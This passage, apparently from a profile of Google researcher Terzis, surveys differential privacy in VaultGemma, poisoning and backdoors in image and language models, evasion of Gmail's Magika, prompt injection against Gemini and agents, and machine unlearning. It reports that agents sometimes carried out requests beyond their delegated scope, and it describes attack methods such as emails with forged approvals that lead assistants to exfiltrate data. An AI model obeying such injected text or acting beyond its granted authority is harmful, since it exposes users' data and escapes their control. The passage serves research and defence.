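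Eighty tokens make only a short paragraph, but a second batch can produce another 80 without raising ε, because the two batches share no texts. A collection of 560,000 reviews, the size of one of the team's test sets, would make 2,240 batches. The best earlier method drew a new random sample of the private texts for every token, so it could not use separate batches to keep ε from rising.

Public tokens use none of the privacy budget, which helps most with text in a fixed format. When the team generated film records at ε = 1, the public prompt raised the average output from 94 records to 893 and the share of records in a valid format from 81% to 96%.

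The team generated between 2,500 and 200,000 examples for each of its larger tests. In a news-sorting test at ε = 1, a language model given 64 synthetic examples was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% when given 64 real ones. Private training still gave better results when there was plenty of data. The privacy guarantee protects each text separately, so someone who wrote many of them has less protection.

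Terzis returned to the subject in a survey published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, with Ponomareva as first author and Terzis as last. The survey's first version, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), warns that synthetic data is not automatically private, since a model can copy its training examples. It advises organisations to decide first whether they are protecting a record or a person, to test the output with attacks, and to track where it goes. For text, it rates private training as the best method if there is enough data and computing power.

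### VaultGemma and the price of privacy

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, called it the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. They list Terzis among the direct contributors, but the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025) by the VaultGemma Team, names him only in its acknowledgements.

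The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To achieve it, the team used batches averaging about 518,000 sequences. The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an older and slightly larger model from OpenAI. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
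|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna described VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That overstates its performance on HellaSwag, where it scored almost nine points below GPT-2. Privacy may not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) later reported a gap in factual accuracy too, with VaultGemma averaging 43.2% on AI topics and Gemma 3 1B averaging 51.9%.

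Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its continuation with the original. Google found no matches. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, instead used passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

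This is consistent with the guarantee, which treats each copy of a passage as a separate sequence. If five sequences contain the same passage, the limit on their combined influence can loosen from ε = 2 to ε = 10. A phone number that appears on many web pages is therefore much less protected than one that appears once.

Terzis and four Google colleagues, including Amin and Critides, discussed privacy-enhancing technologies, a group of tools that includes differential privacy, in the 2025 paper *Google’s Approach to Protecting Privacy in the Age of AI*. They argue that privacy is "not inherently at odds with utility". They consider it unrealistic to compare a protected product with one that has no protection, because every product needs some. They also argue that these tools make it possible to use data that would otherwise be off limits, and that any loss of accuracy is relatively minor by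 comparison. They acknowledge that private training may make a model less useful.

VaultGemma is a poor example of their argument. Google had already trained an ordinary model on the same data, so differential privacy did not make any new data available, and VaultGemma did much worse than the ordinary model on general-knowledge questions. The paper itself suggests that a team training a language model on public data may find it more practical to filter out personal information than to use differential privacy. The argument is stronger for synthetic text, because a less accurate copy of customers' messages may be the only access available.

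## Securing AI models, and his present role

Terzis's security work at Google addresses how hostile data can change what a model does, which is a separate danger from the leaking of training data. Hostile data may reach the model during training, or later as a file to classify or an email to read.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning was a minor concern when people labelled training images by hand. By 2021, developers were collecting hundreds of millions of captioned images from the open web, where anyone can publish. Contrastive learning uses these images and captions to teach a model which ones belong together, and the model can then classify images it has never seen.

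In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, a 2022 conference paper, Carlini and Terzis measured how few false image-caption pairs an attacker would need to make a model misclassify pictures. In a training set of three million captioned images, altering three (0.0001%) could make the model misclassify one chosen picture. Altering 300 (0.01%) could plant a backdoor, which made the model misclassify pictures carrying a small added patch but otherwise behave normally.

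In 2023, Carlini, Terzis, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and others examined whether an attacker could get even 300 images into a real collection, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Publishers usually distribute these collections as lists of web links, and the picture behind a link can change after the list comes out. The team calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular collections for $60, the same share that the backdoor had needed. One remedy is to publish a digital fingerprint of each image so that anyone who downloads the collection can reject files that have changed, but this also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized.

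Later work suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their percentage of the training data. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, poisoned language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If that holds more widely, poisoning a model does not get harder as its training data grows. But the backdoor they tested only made the models write gibberish, and more complicated behaviour might take more documents.

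### Malware in Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Terzis, Carlini, Milad Nasr and other colleagues studied Magika, a small machine-learning model that Gmail uses when it checks attachments for malicious software. Magika identifies the type of each file and sends the file to whichever of several specialised detectors suits it. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file goes to an unsuitable detector and is more likely to get through.

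Google had released Magika publicly, so an attacker could practise on a copy. According to the paper's abstract on Terzis's Google Research profile, changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and the team sent malware through Gmail. A detector that receives the wrong type of file may still catch it, so malware may evade detection less often than it fools Magika.

The team then developed a defence. Against the protected model, an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. That is nearly four times as many changes as against the unprotected model, for less than a quarter of the success rate. Google's engineers have deployed the defence in Gmail.

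### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that an AI assistant will read. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's emails, and a stranger might have sent one with an instruction to find the user's passport number and send it to an outside address. The assistant receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, and it may act on both. The attacker only needs to send an email, and the potential harm grows with what the assistant is allowed to do.

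In May 2025 Terzis, Chongyang Shi, Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov and others published a paper on how Google tests and trains its Gemini models against such attacks. Much of it concerns adaptive attacks. A developer who tests a defence on a fixed list of known injections learns only whether it stops those injections, but a real attacker whose email fails can rewrite it to get around whatever blocked it. The Gemini team therefore used programs that wrote an injection and repeatedly revised it based on the model's responses.

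Google DeepMind (2025), the company's main AI laboratory, reported that two defences that had looked good worked much less well once the attacks adapted to them. One, known as spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. In the other, the model reviews its own answer for signs of manipulation.

The team had more success with adversarial fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of attacks. It used its automated attacks to produce examples that pair a user's request with material containing an injection, and trained the model to carry out the request and ignore the injection. Google DeepMind said that this significantly lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 without much effect on ordinary tasks, but that "no model is completely immune". Its stated aim was to make attacks harder and more expensive.

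Google added further protection around the model in June 2025. Classifiers scan incoming material for injections, and the software inserts reminders around that material to keep the model on the user's task. It also removes suspicious links, which could leak private data through a web address. Gemini must ask the user before taking some risky actions, and it notifies users when it has blocked an attack. Terzis also co-wrote *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with Edoardo Debenedetti, Carlini, Tramèr and others. The paper proposes a protective system around the language model so that security does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

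### Newer Gemini models

For a time there was little public evidence on later versions. In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared the large AI companies' disclosures and found no published prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. Anthropic had published results for four kinds of use, including coding and web browsing.

But outside testing was growing. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents (AI systems that take actions for a user) without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported that attacks succeeded against all 13 models. Their paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, but none from Google.

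Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. According to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, Google said that attacks on Argon succeeded 0.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark that allows 15 adaptive attempts. Future AGI, which sells security tools for AI models, still advises readers to treat any text a model retrieves as untrusted.

A second security company, PromptArmor, found somewhat higher rates of successful attacks in November 2026. Its *FrontierBreach* hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counts how often the attacker achieves an aim such as stealing data.

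| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 |

The two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates of the 22 that PromptArmor lists, but their margins overlap, so their order could be due to chance. The improvement over Gemini 3.6 Flash is large, but Flash is a cheaper kind of model than Argon. PromptArmor also generated its test cases in advance from real-world attacks. A low rate on such tests is weaker evidence than a low rate against an attacker who keeps adapting to the model, which was the main lesson of the 2025 Gemini work.

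### Why agents may stay vulnerable

Even adaptive tests usually look for text that reads like an order to the assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this misses the harder cases. In their example, the sender of an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. The assistant needs to know whether the approval is real, but it can't tell from the text. If it ignores every such statement, it will also ignore genuine approvals and be much less useful.

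They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether information may be shared depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. An attacker can lie about any of these things, choosing a lie that would make the action proper if it were true.

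The formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker forged it. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, *p*. It then obeys the forged request with probability *p* and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add to 1. An agent that grants 90% of the genuine requests of this kind will also grant 90% of the forgeries.

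The argument depends on whether such pairs of situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that their proof does not establish this. An agent that can verify a digital signature, look up the approval in the company's records or ask the user can often tell the two situations apart. But each check covers only some lies, and an agent that keeps asking its user is no longer working independently. The "always" in the title is therefore a prediction about highly independent agents with limited means of checking, not a theorem about every assistant.

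Their experiments support the prediction, at least for simple assistants. They asked an email assistant only to read and summarise, then sent it messages designed to make it reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to 0.67% of the initial messages. A second copy of the model then rewrote the messages, in three separate runs of up to 15 rounds for each case. At least one rewritten message worked in 96.7% of the cases. Most of the successful messages contained a forged statement of permission from the user. The best of them, unchanged, worked on Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time. That rate comes from hand-picked attacks on a bare model, so it does not show how often Google's full product would fail.

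Defences aimed at suspicious wording did badly. Two classifiers from Meta were tested on telling emails that falsely claimed permission from almost identical emails that didn't. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version of Meta's Llama model with extra training against injections replied without permission to 88.2% of the emails that claimed it, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary version. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the extra training may have taught the model to resist familiar attack phrases but not to judge what the user had allowed. This result comes from one model and one set of emails, and adversarial fine-tuning of the kind Google used on Gemini might do better.

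Agents sometimes failed even without an attacker. In another test, users delegated a certain kind of task to an agent, which then received a request outside that scope. Gemini 3 Pro carried out 32.2% of these requests when it had seen no earlier exchanges, and 24.2% when it had seen several legitimate ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell further, from 29.9% to 7.0%. Explicit instructions can help a great deal. When one message combined a permitted task with a request to send an unapproved email to an outsider, GPT-5.4 sent the email in 34% of cases, but in none after the user had said that outside messages needed approval.

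### Removing information from a model

Machine unlearning is meant to remove things a model should not have absorbed, such as poisoned examples, a private address or a copyrighted character, without the expense of training the model again. The privacy onion experiments had already shown that deleting some examples can expose others. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, A. Feder Cooper, Terzis and 35 co-authors, several of them law professors, object that people expect unlearning to do two different jobs. ML Anthology lists the paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

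Cooper and colleagues argue that removing the influence of certain data from a model does not stop the model from producing unwanted content. In their example, a company could delete every picture of Spider-Man from its training data and retrain the model from scratch, which is the most thorough removal possible. The new model would still have learned about masks, spiders, red and blue costumes and comic-book art, and could combine them into something very like Spider-Man. This ability to generalise makes models useful, but it also means that no one can list in advance all the data that might contribute to an unwanted output. A user can also describe the missing character in a prompt.

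Blocking a model's output also doesn't remove the information behind it. A filter can block pictures of Spider-Man, but everything the model learned about him stays in its parameters, and someone with a copy of the model and no filter could still extract it.

The distinction matters because laws have different aims. A person who invokes the European right to erasure wants an organisation to delete their data, and filtering the output does not do that. In a copyright dispute, a court may compare the model's output with the protected work, and the two may still be similar even if the work was deleted from the training data. Safety depends largely on how people use an answer, since the same chemistry can help a student or a poisoner. Cooper and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be a useful tool but is not a general way to control a model. A regulator who only orders a company to make a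 model "unlearn" something has not specified what the company must achieve or how anyone would check it.

Researchers who develop unlearning methods can reply that partial removal is still useful. Nathaniel Li and colleagues made that case in 2024 in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of questions that stand in for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Their method greatly lowered models' scores on the dangerous biology and cyber questions and largely preserved their general abilities. A company that offers a model only through its own service can use unlearning alongside other safeguards to make misuse harder, and it does not need to prove that every trace of the knowledge is gone.

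This is a fair answer for safety, though a weak one for a legal duty to delete. However, later in 2024 Jakub Łucki, Tramèr and others recovered most of the supposedly lost abilities from models treated this way, in some cases by training them further on only ten unrelated examples. Anyone who can download a model can do the same, so the defence is much stronger for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

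### Present role

In December 2025, Terzis's own web page described him as a software engineer at Google Research who led a group working on privacy and security for machine-learning systems. The Gemini paper of May 2025 instead lists him at Google DeepMind, a separate part of the company. He may have moved between the two, or the undated web page may have been out of date. His Google Research profile was online in February 2026 and included his 2025 papers, but gave no job title. He was therefore at Google throughout 2025, most probably leading that group, but his division and title in late 2026 are uncertain.
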